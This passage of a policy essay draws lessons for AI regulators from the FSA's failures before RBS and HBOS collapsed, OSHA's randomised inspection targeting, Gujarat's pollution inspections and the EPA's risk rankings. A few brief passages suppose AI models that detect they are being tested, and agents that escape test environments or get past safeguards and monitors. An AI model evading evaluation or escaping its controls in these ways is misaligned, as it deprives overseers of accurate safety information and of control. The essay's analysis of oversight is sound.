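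The agency also compared each bank's score with those of its peers. This could reveal a bank that was riskier than the rest, but not a mistake about all of them, and the big banks depended on many of the same markets. RBS's probability score stayed in the medium-high band until February 2008, five months after customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. Supervisors had put RBS on an internal watchlist in November 2007, so they were already more worried than the score implied.

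In 2006 the FSA introduced a "regulatory dividend" for firms that had good controls and were open with it. These firms could expect lighter supervision, such as less frequent assessments, more reliance on their own managers or even lower capital requirements. RBS earned the dividend in 2006 and again in 2007, and its list of required actions fell from 42 in 2005 to 16. Once supervisors trusted a bank they checked it less, so they were less likely to discover that they shouldn't have trusted it. The FSA later decided that cooperation and adequate controls should have been the minimum for every bank. The EU's AI Office runs a similar risk when it asks fewer questions of the developers that cooperate with it.

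### One topic in 61

From January 2006 to July 2007 the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, one of which concerned the soundness of banks. The chief executive's reports to the board covered 110 items, and one of those concerned bank soundness. The managing director responsible for the big high-street banks reported 229 items, of which five touched on it. Two of those five, about rival bids by RBS and Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, dealt with how the FSA and the Dutch central bank would share responsibility rather than with the dangers of a takeover. Minutes don't record everything, and some directors recalled talking informally about the risks to banks and thinking them manageable.

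The number of people supervising RBS was also small, and it fell just as the danger grew.

| Date | Supervisors for RBS | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 | Full risk assessment |
| October 2006 | 7.5 | First regulatory dividend |
| September 2007 | 5 | RBS bidding for ABN AMRO; Northern Rock in trouble |
| October 2007 | 4.5 | Takeover completed |
| October 2008 | 7 | RBS fails |
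| June 2011 | 23 | After the FSA's reforms |

From February 2007 the same team also supervised Barclays, so the figures for 2007 and 2008 are half the size of the joint team. At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people in more than 50 countries, about 50,000 for each supervisor. One person covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays. When that person left in September 2007, a colleague took on the work alongside other duties until the following April.

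The ABN AMRO bid came at a bad time for this team, which supervised both rival bidders. RBS was about to borrow heavily, much of it short-term, to buy a bank that had given it little information beyond "two lever arch folders and a CD". The FSA had no formal duty to approve the deal, and senior managers expected the supervisors to assess it on top of their normal work. On 25 October 2007, just after the takeover closed, the supervisors sent RBS's board the results of a full risk assessment that left out the risks of the takeover.

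The FSA team supervising RBS held 511 meetings with the bank between 2005 and its failure, more than the average for RBS's peers. The team spent a good deal of its time on customer treatment, but also on prudential work. New international capital rules, known as Basel II, let large banks use their own computer models to calculate how much capital they needed, and the FSA had to check the models. This occupied much of the FSA's specialist staff in 2006 and 2007. It did nothing to make RBS safer, because the new rules still allowed banks to hold far too little capital.

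### A warning that faded

HBOS, another large bank that failed in October 2008, shows how attention to soundness could fade. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the FSA's successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), examines its collapse. In January 2004 supervisors warned HBOS about its rapidly growing commercial property lending, asked for a plan to secure stable funding, and raised its minimum capital ratio from 9% to 9.5%. The weaknesses they had identified later brought the bank down.

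By December 2004 a review by the accountants PwC had found that HBOS's risk management was generally working well. Supervisors withdrew the extra capital requirement and dropped funding from their list of priorities. They spent much of the next two and a half years on Basel II and Treating Customers Fairly. Staff turnover made it harder to connect old warnings with new ones. Of the seven people on the wider team in January 2005, only one was still there in June 2006. Funding returned to the top of the list in September 2007, when HBOS could do little about it.

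### How far the double duty explains the failure

The FSA gave several reasons for neglecting soundness. Its leaders, like most bankers and officials at the time, believed that financial innovation had made markets more stable and that the new capital rules would keep banks safe. Politicians pressed it not to burden an industry that competed with New York. In 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That year the FSA's chairman reassured the prime minister, Tony Blair, that only six staff supervised HSBC, one of the country's largest banks. The agency also thought that having two jobs put it at risk of giving soundness less attention in calm periods.

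The last reason fits the board's agendas and the supervisors' workload, but there is reason to doubt that it was the main cause. The FSA judged that its supervision mattered less to RBS's failure than the internationally agreed capital rules. Its investigators found no sign that RBS had broken the minimum capital requirement. Under later, stricter rules, the bank's best-quality capital would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, while the largest banks now need about 9.5% in normal times.

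The Netherlands separated prudential supervision from conduct supervision in 2002, but its government still had to put €10 billion into the bank ING in 2008 and buy the Dutch parts of Fortis, another bank. Australia had separated them in 1998, and none of its big banks needed state capital, although the government guaranteed their borrowing. Two countries are too few to show whether separation helps, but the Dutch case shows that a separate prudential regulator can also miss the danger.

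Politicians might have pressed a separate regulator just as hard. Best Advice, a news site for mortgage advisers, reported that Andrew Tyrie, then chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, rejected this pressure as an excuse. He argued that the law had made the FSA independent precisely so that it could resist. He was right that the FSA could have objected. Its board saw the chairman's letter to Blair and raised no objection, probably because the members agreed with it.

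Splitting responsibility for the stability of the whole system among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA may also have been part of the problem. Ministers told the Commons in 2011 that "in reality no one took responsibility" (Parallel Parliament, *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)*, 2011). The Bank had a duty to protect stability but few tools for doing so, and the FSA, which had the tools, had too many other duties.

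The mistaken belief that markets were stable probably mattered most. When the FSA's leaders lost that belief in the summer of 2007, they turned to bank soundness within weeks, even though the agency still had the same two jobs. But having two jobs made the mistake easier to miss, because the agency could neglect one and still look busy. A board responsible only for bank soundness would have had to fill its meetings with the subject, and somebody might have asked why RBS depended so heavily on short-term loans.

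Hiring more supervisors would have cost little compared with the loss on the RBS shareholding. Raising the teams for ten big banks to the size that RBS's reached in 2011 would have required 185 more people. At an assumed £150,000 each, they would have cost about £28 million a year, or 9% of the FSA's budget in 2006–07. Ten years of that spending would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one loss the size of the RBS shareholding's by about three percentage points. But the FSA found that the RBS team mostly did what managers asked of it, and managers had told supervisors that it was not their job to question a bank's strategy, so extra people with the same instructions might have achieved little.

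### Goals that are hard to measure

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) offers a general explanation for failures like this. Eric Biber, a law professor, studies agencies that Congress has told to pursue several goals at once. He argues that an agency will tend to neglect a goal if outsiders can't easily measure progress towards it and work on it interferes with a goal they can measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must supply timber and also protect wildlife. Timber is easy to measure, and critics have long accused the service of putting it first.

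Staff time is enough to create such a conflict. Suppose a manager has ten supervisors and reports to Parliament each year. If she moves one supervisor from soundness to customer treatment, she can report more firms inspected and more refunds. The chance of a bank failure may rise slightly, but her report won't show it. Next year she has the same reason to move another. She needn't be lazy or corrupt to do this, and may sincerely think she is helping more people.

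The theory only partly fits the FSA, because bank soundness was measured, though misleadingly. The BBC's *The safety of banks wasn't on FSA agenda* reports that the rules then in force made RBS appear to have about five times as much loss-absorbing capital as it really had. This reassured the agency, and a misleading measure may be worse than none. Safety tests could mislead an AI regulator in the same way if a model detects that it is being tested.

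The US experience suggests that how an agency sees its main job also matters. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gained the power to ban abusive mortgage lending in 1994, but it saw itself mainly as a guardian of banks and the economy. It issued broad rules only in July 2008, so in the US case consumers lost out.

Biber doubts that agencies can usually correct the imbalance themselves, because habit is strong and they recruit people committed to their main mission. Congress could take back the difficult decisions, but it has little time. It could order an agency to develop better measures of the neglected goal, though staff may resist. It could also let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, can block federal projects that threaten endangered species. Blocking powers work better than comments but bring delay and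 lawsuits.

### What Carrigan found

Christopher Carrigan, a professor at George Washington University, tested the idea across a broad set of US federal agencies. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), he found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. This correlation doesn't prove that extra programmes cause poor performance, because Congress may give the most programmes to the agencies with the hardest jobs. But Carrigan also examined how extra programmes might do harm, and found that agencies struggled largely because some programmes required them to support the same people or firms that others required them to restrain, which left staff unsure of the priorities.

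On this evidence, the FSA's legal duty to consider the competitiveness of British finance did more harm than its combination of conduct and prudential work. Conduct and prudential work both meant restraining banks, but the competitiveness duty meant helping the industry the FSA policed. That conflict returned after the agency was split, when Parliament gave both successors a secondary objective in 2023 to promote the industry's competitiveness and growth. The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict because it both promotes and polices AI.

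In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which includes a study of how the US regulated offshore drilling before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, Carrigan concludes that keeping an agency's missions together is better in some cases. If a government gives them to different agencies, those agencies may coordinate poorly. An agency that ranks its missions instead of separating them may neglect the lower-ranked ones.

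### Two regulators instead of one

In April 2013 the British government split the FSA's work between two regulators. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, began supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The FCA took over conduct, along with the soundness of thousands of smaller firms. A committee at the Bank now watches the stability of the whole system, to close the gap that the three earlier bodies had left. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, hoped that the PRA would keep its attention on soundness "even when most of the world assumes" that the danger is low.

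No large British bank has since needed a rescue like that of RBS, but it is hard to credit the split for this. International rules now require far more capital, and regulators had gained new tools, including powers over banks' total borrowing, according to the Treasury Committee's statement in Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*. The FSA had also raised the RBS team to 23 and its risk specialists from 87 to 253 by June 2011, almost two years before the split.

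Separation has not guaranteed attention to conduct either. London Capital & Finance, a small FCA-authorised firm, collapsed in 2019 after about 11,600 people had invested £237 million in its bonds. A judge's inquiry found that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. The split also creates some duplication. When customers of the bank TSB lost access to their accounts after an IT failure in 2018, both regulators investigated, and they jointly fined the bank in 2022. The FCA kept most of the enforcement staff although the PRA supervised the banks, and in 2016 MPs asked the government to look again at creating a separate enforcement body.

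A government that splits an agency still has to choose between harms when it sets the new agencies' budgets. The PRA's director can't transfer supervisors to customer complaints, but a finance minister in a calm year can cut one agency's budget and raise another's. A separate agency is also an easier target. After the crisis, the US Congress moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the bureau's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. Britain has already divided its AI work this way, and its equality regulator has received much less new money than its AI testers.

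In 2009 the FSA's board agreed on a less drastic remedy than a break-up. If the agency stayed whole, it should have two sub-boards, one for firms' soundness and one for their conduct, so that each subject would always have a group responsible for it. The new government announced the break-up in June 2010, before the FSA had tried this. A similar division would suit an office such as the New York attorney general's AI unit, whose lawyers work on both scams and frontier developers. The unit could give each subject its own senior lawyer and a minimum number of staff, and require a written reason for going below that minimum. Staff could still move between subjects in an emergency, but the head of the unit would have to be aware of it.

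## US workplace inspections and where an inspector does most good

The FBI and the Financial Services Authority had to guess how much harm one more agent or supervisor would prevent. Researchers have measured this for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules. OSHA and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them a year, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. At that rate the average workplace would wait more than a century for an inspector, so it matters a great deal which ones OSHA picks.

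### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

OSHA responds to deaths, serious accidents and complaints, and plans its other visits itself. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied its main programme for planned visits, Site-Specific Targeting, using the lists for 2001 to 2010. Each year the programme worked roughly as follows:

1. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous year.
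2. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list.
3. Each of its 81 area offices estimated how many workplaces on its list it had time to inspect.
4. Software picked that number at random, and inspectors turned up unannounced.

The lottery was in effect an experiment, because the workplaces the software picked differed from the others on the list only by luck. Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 workplaces it picked with 9,164 it passed over, counting a workplace again each time it appeared on a list. Over the next five years, each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, meaning injuries that kept someone off work. That was a 9% reduction from the roughly 27 expected without an inspection. At roughly $53,500 per injury in medical bills, lost wages and other costs, each inspection saved about $125,000, or 35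 times what OSHA spent on it.

Employers reported these injuries themselves, which could bias the result either way. A visit might frighten a manager into keeping better records, which would make injuries seem to rise, or into hiding injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues concentrated on serious injuries partly because employers find them harder to leave out. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, their article in The Regulatory Review, describes an earlier study they did in California. It found a similar effect, with random inspections cutting injury rates by 9.4%.

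### Most injuries or most injuries averted

OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by how dangerous they had been. An inspector prevents the most harm by going where her visit will change the most, which can be somewhere else. Suppose she has time for one of these three visits:

| Workplace | Serious injuries expected over five years | Share a visit would prevent | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat plant | 60 | 5% | 3 |
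| Warehouse | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Sawmill | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The meat plant has the most injuries, but an inspector would prevent more than twice as many at the warehouse as at the meat plant. Perhaps the meat plant has already fixed everything an inspector can spot and its remaining injuries come from repetitive work, while the warehouse has conveyor belts without guards. Black and Baldwin's Millco example follows the same logic, but they had to invent the effect of enforcement, while Johnson and colleagues could estimate it from the lottery.

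Researchers trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have, based on its industry, size, location and past record. They used another to estimate how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace, by comparing similar workplaces that had and had not been inspected. They then calculated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections under different rules for choosing workplaces.

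| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, as a multiple of the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over several past years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted | 2.1 |
| Most injuries averted, as predicted | 2.2 |

Better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade, according to the researchers' article in The Regulatory Review. The simplest change, looking further back at injury records, would have achieved three-quarters of the improvement. Conversable Economist suggests this is because a firm that has one bad episode every twenty years can jump to the top of a list based on a single year, and an inspector who arrives two years later finds little to fix. Injury rates can also mislead inspectors about where they can prevent the most injuries. A workshop with 50 workers and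 6 injuries has a rate of 12 per 100, twice that of a factory with 1,000 workers and 60 injuries, but a 9% reduction at the factory prevents ten times as many injuries as the same reduction at the workshop. A simple rule is also easier for OSHA to explain to an angry employer than a machine-learning model.

The last two rules in the table target different things but did almost equally well, as you would expect if a visit prevents about the same share of injuries everywhere. If that share were 9% at each of the three invented workplaces, visits would avert 5.4, 3.6 and 1.8 injuries, and the meat plant would come first under both rules. In reality the share surely varies, but probably much less than the number of injuries does. The share is also harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without a visit. Researchers can check a forecast of injuries against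 what later happened at uninspected workplaces, and this forecast explained nearly 70% of the variation. Targeting by forecast injuries came out slightly ahead on the lists for 2007 to 2010, but the margins of error are too wide to say which rule was better.

An AI regulator shouldn't assume that targeting the largest sources of harm will prevent the most harm. OSHA inspects firms with a known address and an owner it can fine, but some sources of AI harm are out of a regulator's reach. Suppose an anonymous operator abroad runs an app that makes 100,000 fake nude images a month, and a large platform hosts another 20,000. Months of letters to the app might remove none, while one letter to the platform might remove 15,000. An office that ranked targets by number of images would spend its year on the app.

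Sending inspectors where they avert the most harm has its own drawback. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, ask whether regulators should spend their effort on "easy wins" or "hard cases". If inspectors visit only the firms that respond, stubborn firms go more or less unregulated, and the responsive ones will think this unfair. They may also learn that they can avoid inspections by being stubborn. The OSHA estimates leave this out because they assume that employers would behave the same under a new targeting rule. An agency can limit the damage by pursuing a few hard cases to set an example, even where doing so averts little harm directly.

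### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

OSHA gave its area offices little say over which workplaces on the list they inspected, but the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat chose which industrial plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of plants, on condition that it assigned the extra visits at random. They compared this group with plants that the regulator kept inspecting at its usual rate.

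Doubling inspections only slightly increased compliance with pollution limits. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices did, so Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. To test this, they modeled a regulator that roughly knows how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will cut the most pollution, and fitted the model to the experiment's results. They found that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. A visit the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as a random one.

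Hiring more inspectors can therefore achieve little if nobody tells them where to go. If a targeted visit cuts pollution by three tonnes and a random one cuts it by one, an office that makes 100 targeted visits cuts 300 tonnes. Another 100 random visits would cut only 100 more.

This is consistent with the OSHA study, in which random visits worked well, because OSHA held its lottery among workplaces it already knew to be dangerous. Those on its primary list averaged 12.8 injuries per 100 workers that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across private industry. A lottery among all firms mostly sends inspectors to places with little to fix, but one within a good shortlist can do a lot of good and lets the agency measure how much.

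The threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and the regulator's information about pollution was still poor. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further. Discretion does not always help. The legal services inspectors who spent their summers at the seaside also had discretion. It helps when officials know something that the score leaves out and want to use it. For example, a caseworker at a privacy regulator might notice that three vague complaints, each too minor to investigate, all concern software from the same vendor.

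Officials may also choose the wrong targets if their managers count the wrong thing. Conversable Economist gives the example of the US tax agency, which audits many low-income people because computers can easily detect their mistakes. If it audited ten people who earn over $10 million and recovered $500,000 from one of them, nine audits would find nothing, but the average audit would still raise $50,000. An AI regulator that counts violations will similarly look for missing web pages rather than biased software.

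### The risks that never reach the list

Any rule for choosing the most important visits leaves out a large number of firms that look safe. Black and Baldwin developed their 2012 article with the environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland, whose lower risks included septic tanks, dry cleaners and small waste sites. Officials who label such a site "low risk" are really saying that it is a low priority. Black and Baldwin think this can go wrong in several ways:

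- Small risks add up. Thousands of farms may each wash a little effluent into the same river. An office that scores each farm sees thousands of small risks, while one that scores the practice sees a large one.
- Risks change. A site may switch to a more dangerous chemical between reviews.
- Some risks are low only because a firm manages them well, and its good managers may leave or grow complacent once inspectors stop coming.

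Ireland had more than 300,000 septic tanks, far too many for routine visits, and most owners had no expertise and rarely thought about theirs. At a workshop, regulators looked for cheaper methods, such as testing the water downstream to find where to look more closely, asking owners to certify their own tanks, and working with manufacturers on better designs. They would also make a small number of random inspections.

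Random inspections take almost no planning, and the firms chosen have no grounds to say they were singled out. If the agency publicises the inspections, they can also deter firms that expect to escape notice. Their greatest use is probably to test whether the agency's scores are right. Suppose 2% of the firms that an agency ranks as safe are hiding a serious problem. Inspecting 100 of the firms ranked as safe, chosen at random, would have an 87% chance of finding at least one with a serious problem. If the inspections found none, the true share would very likely be below 3%, and the agency could leave the firms it ranks as safe alone with more confidence.

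OSHA needs such checks because it relies on what employers report. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and away from firms whose rates are low because their records are inaccurate. In the early 2000s, OSHA added 200 randomly chosen workplaces with low reported rates to one year's inspection list, according to ISHN's *Are you on OSHA's hit list*. The US Department of Labor (2025) updated the inspection programme in May 2025. Inspectors may now select a workplace if its injury rate is high, rising or markedly below the industry average, or if the employer sent in no data, according to Claims Journal (2025).

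Britain's privacy regulator could borrow the idea. If it investigates a quarter of its 40,000 complaints a year, it archives 30,000. Checking a random 1% of those would mean 300 cases, or about 150 days' work at half a day each, less than one person's working year. If one in a hundred archived complaints concerned a company that was mistreating thousands of people, the sample would find about three such companies a year, and managers would learn how much their triage was missing. The EU's AI Office could likewise send a few of its information requests to randomly chosen signatories of its Code of Practice, so that cooperative companies still have some chance of being checked.

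### AI harms that suit this method

OSHA's approach depends on harms being countable, frequent and spread across many firms. Biased hiring fits best, and New York City's Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for proactive checks. Privacy breaches and fake intimate images also fit reasonably well. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, could send test removal requests to a random sample of platforms and count how many removed the image within the required 48 hours. Disinformation fits badly because nobody can count the voters a false claim misled or trace them to one company.

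For hiring, a regulator should count the people affected as well as looking at the impact ratio that Local Law 144 makes employers publish. Imagine two employers whose tools each pass 60% of men:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women screened each month | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share of women who pass | 40% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Extra women who pass if a visit halves the gap | 1,000 | 100 |

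The small employer has by far the worse ratio, so an office that ranked employers by ratio would go there first, but it would help a tenth as many women there as at the larger employer.

The office would first need the data. American employers must keep a log of work injuries, and OSHA built its lists from those logs. Employers don't log the qualified applicants whom their software wrongly rejects, and mostly don't know who they are. A city could demand selection rates by sex and ethnicity from a random sample of employers, inspect half of those with the widest gaps, and compare the two halves a year later. This would detect only large effects. Johnson and colleagues needed about 16,000 records to measure a 9% fall in injuries, and a study of 200 employers could easily miss an effect of that size.

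Catastrophic risk meets none of these conditions. No AI system has caused an incident with mass casualties, so there is no record from which to predict one. Few companies train frontier models, and a regulator can talk to all of them, so it hardly needs a rule for choosing which to visit. The regulator would also learn almost nothing from a lottery. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and close supervision would halve it. If the regulator supervised five and left five alone for twenty years, it should expect one catastrophe among the unsupervised firms and half of one among the others. Chance could easily produce more catastrophes among the supervised firms, and no government would accept such an experiment.

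A regulator still has to decide by judgement which models and dangers to test, and how deeply. The OSHA method also doesn't show how to split staff between bias and weapons, because it compares only visits that prevent the same kind of harm.

### Near misses as a partial substitute

Regulators of other rare disasters study near misses instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, the commission's analysts check which safety systems were still available and estimate the probability that the event could have led to core damage. They call the event a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. This lets them compare the risk from a failed pump with the risk from a power cut, even if neither hurt anyone.

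AI regulators are starting to receive similar material in the incident reports that developers must now file. An analyst could work through a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose she judges that agents that escape from a test have a 1 in 50 chance of reaching a system that controls something dangerous, and that the people running that system would then fail to stop them 1 time in 10. Each escape would then have a 1 in 500 chance of ending in disaster. If one developer has five escapes a year and another has one, she has a reason to spend more time on the first.

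Those two probabilities are guesses, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. The analyst can probably use this method to rank incidents, but she shouldn't take the 1 in 500 literally. The method also covers only dangers that give some warning. A model that helps someone make a pathogen might cause no incident that its developer notices until people fall ill.

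Regulators must also choose the right warning signs to track. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe from such explosions. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in them is little evidence that a tank won't overflow. Similarly, a drop in complaints about a chatbot is poor evidence that its developer can control its most capable agents. Failed safeguards, disabled monitors and unauthorised access during tests are much more direct warning signs.

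The developer that reports the most incidents may be the one that looks hardest for them, just as an honest employer can report a higher injury rate than one that hides its accidents. OSHA dealt with this by comparing the survey answers of a random sample of workplaces with their injury logs and imposing large fines if the two did not match. If New York's DIGIT office gained the power to see developers' monitoring records, it could ask each large developer for its records from a few random weeks each year and look for unreported incidents.

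## The EPA's ranking of unlike risks and attempts to rank AI risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to divide its effort among problems as different as cancer from radon gas in homes and the loss of wetlands, whereas OSHA can compare a sawmill with a warehouse because both injure workers. In 1986 the EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, asked staff to compare the main problems the agency dealt with, which led to the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987).

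The idea grew out of a budget problem. In 1984 Congress greatly expanded the EPA's work on hazardous waste, and Al Alm, then the agency's deputy head, had to find the money. He recalled in *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal, that he made the immediate decisions with hardly any analysis. The policy office then studied the question and found a wide gap between the risks many programmes dealt with and the resources they received. But their managers had taken no part in the study and were wary of its results, so Thomas brought together about 75 senior managers and experts from across the agency.

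### Thirty-one problems on four lists

The task force worked as follows:

1. It divided the agency's work into 31 problems, mostly along the lines of existing laws and programmes.
2. It considered only the risk that remained after existing controls.
3. It ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare", which meant damage to property and other economic losses.

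Members often had to use their own judgement because data were missing. They never combined the four lists, because there was no accepted way to add one kind of harm to another. Indoor radon, for example, ranked high for health and low for ecology, while the pollution of rivers and lakes ranked the opposite way. Ranking one above the other overall would have required deciding how much ecological damage was equivalent to a given number of cancers.

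In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 on 15 environmental problems.

| Problem | Task force's ranking | Public's ranking, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | Medium to low | 1 |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | 3 |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | 10 |
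| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | 11 |
| Global warming | Low for health, high for ecology and welfare | 15 |

The task force concluded that the "EPA's priorities appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with estimated risk". This is unsurprising, since voters elect the Congress that writes the EPA's laws and sets its budget. GAO pointed out that the agency worked under about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left it little room to move money towards the larger risks.

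The public and the task force judged risks partly by different criteria. The task force added up harm across the whole country, and few people live near a hazardous waste site. Allen noted that people also care whether they chose a risk, can control it and have someone to blame. The public also distinguished national problems from local ones. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste a most serious problem, but only 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their own health.

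A mismatch between spending and remaining risk doesn't prove that the money is misallocated. Suppose hazardous waste causes 50 cancers a year with the EPA's programme and would cause 500 without it, while indoor air pollution has no programme and causes 200. A ranking by remaining risk puts indoor air first. If Congress moved the whole waste budget there and eliminated all 200 cancers, waste would go back to causing 500, and the total would rise from 250 to 500. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, the task force acknowledged that some problems might have ranked low on its lists because of the agency's work.

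### The 1990 review and what followed

Alm thought *Unfinished Business* had little effect on the agency's priorities. But it impressed William Reilly, who became administrator in 1989 and asked the EPA's outside scientific advisers to check it. Their 39-member committee, drawn from universities, state governments, industry and campaign groups, reported its findings in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

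Reilly's advisers were also supposed to merge the four lists into two as far as possible, but they only partly succeeded. One panel sorted risks to ecology and welfare into high, medium and low groups, without ranking the problems within each group. It rated habitat loss, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change as high risks. It rated oil spills as low because ecosystems usually recover from them. The health panel doubted that the available data were good enough to rank health risks accurately. It named only the four best-supported dangers: outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, chemicals at work and contaminated drinking water.

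The advisers also criticised the list of 31 problems. Some entries were pollutants, some were sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and some were groups of people, such as workers. One chemical could therefore count under several headings. Because the list followed the agency's programmes, it also left out habitat loss, which the advisers considered one of the most serious problems.

The first of their ten recommendations was to direct effort to the best opportunities for reducing risk, which is close to the idea of averted harm. A third panel took this further by listing 60 possible measures against 13 of the problems and proposing to judge each by how much risk it would remove, how likely it was to work, how quickly it would work, and how much it would cost. The committee also wanted the agency to give ecosystems as much weight as human health, let risk guide its budget wherever the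 law allowed, and make more use of market incentives and public information.

Reilly said in 1991 that these principles were already guiding his budget. He also began a voluntary scheme to halve emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by the end of 1995. Other agencies copied the method, and *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) describes rankings by public agencies at every level of government. But Congress did not rewrite the EPA's laws around risk, and the next administrator, Carol Browner, dropped risk from the agency's guiding principles. Environmental groups had reportedly asked for this, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review by Esty, a former EPA official.

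The environmental groups had reason to be suspicious. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had campaigned to require a 23-criteria analysis of every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Esty, who supports risk analysis, thought the purpose was to hamstring the agency. A method meant to shift effort from small risks to large ones had become an argument for doing less about both. If an AI regulator publishes a ranking, its critics could likewise use it to argue for ending work on the lower-ranked risks.

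### The case against ranking

Supporters and opponents of the EPA's approach debated it at a conference in November 1992, and *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects the papers.

Donald Hornstein, a law professor, objected in the book that experts' models are not neutral and hide value choices in the numbers. He also thought a technical process favours interests that can afford to hire scientists, economists and lawyers. Reilly's advisers had conceded that ranking risks involves values, asking whether a risk to old people is more or less serious than the same risk to infants. They thought such judgements should influence a ranking, but a reader who sees only the finished list can't tell which ones did.

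Critics also complained that national totals hide who bears the harm. If 1,000 people live beside a waste site that gives each of them a 1 in 100 chance of dying, and 100 million people face a 1 in 5 million chance from something in their food, the expected deaths are 10 and 20. The food therefore ranks first, although each neighbour of the site faces 50,000 times the risk. Poorer people often live closer to pollution. A ranking of AI harms could have the same problem if it put a minor privacy breach that touched millions above a faulty facial recognition system that kept locking a few thousand Black couriers out of their jobs.

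Others objected to ranking problems at all, because an agency has to choose between solutions. The book presents three alternatives: stopping pollution at its source, putting the most burdened communities first, and pushing industry to develop cleaner technology. One factory redesign might remove a chemical from the air, the water and the workplace at once, and ranking these problems separately would understate its benefit. Some critics also thought that gathering data for the rankings would delay action on obvious dangers.

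Esty answered that agencies trade risks off whether or not they analyse them, and that if they don't do it openly, public alarm and lobbying will determine the trade-offs. His example was Superfund, the programme for cleaning up old waste sites, which Congress created after the Love Canal scandal in New York State and which he considered badly designed and wasteful. He thought better methods could correct most of the flaws critics had found. His reply is good on lobbyists, who can influence a hidden decision at least as easily as a published one, but less convincing on who bears the harm, because better data can't determine how much extra weight the 1,000 neighbours deserve. The two sides were closer on the third objection than they sounded. Alm agreed that managers must ultimately rank the reductions they can achieve, because a moderate risk may cost much less to cut than a larger one.

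### Who decides what counts as one risk

Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that choosing which risks to list before ranking them always involves political choices. They imagine farmers using a sheep-dip chemical that gets into streams. An environmental regulator sees a risk to rivers and a health regulator sees a risk to people, and each may give it a different priority. British regulators also viewed fake intimate images from Grok differently, with Ofcom treating them as illegal content and the ICO as misused personal data.

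Baldwin and Black describe three influences on what regulators notice. The first is the regulators' own ideas. Before 2008, financial regulators believed it was enough to check each bank separately, so they missed the danger from connections between banks. The second is practical. Officials who oversaw US offshore drilling knew that new technology brought serious environmental risks, but they had no rules for it, so their agency in effect ignored them until the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The third is reputation. Ireland's environmental regulator lists bad smells as a risk because people complain about them so often.

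Under practical pressure, regulators also tend to favour frequent, visible problems over rare ones with worse consequences. An AI office with a full complaints inbox and no power to inspect frontier models would face this pressure even if its staff sincerely feared a catastrophe.

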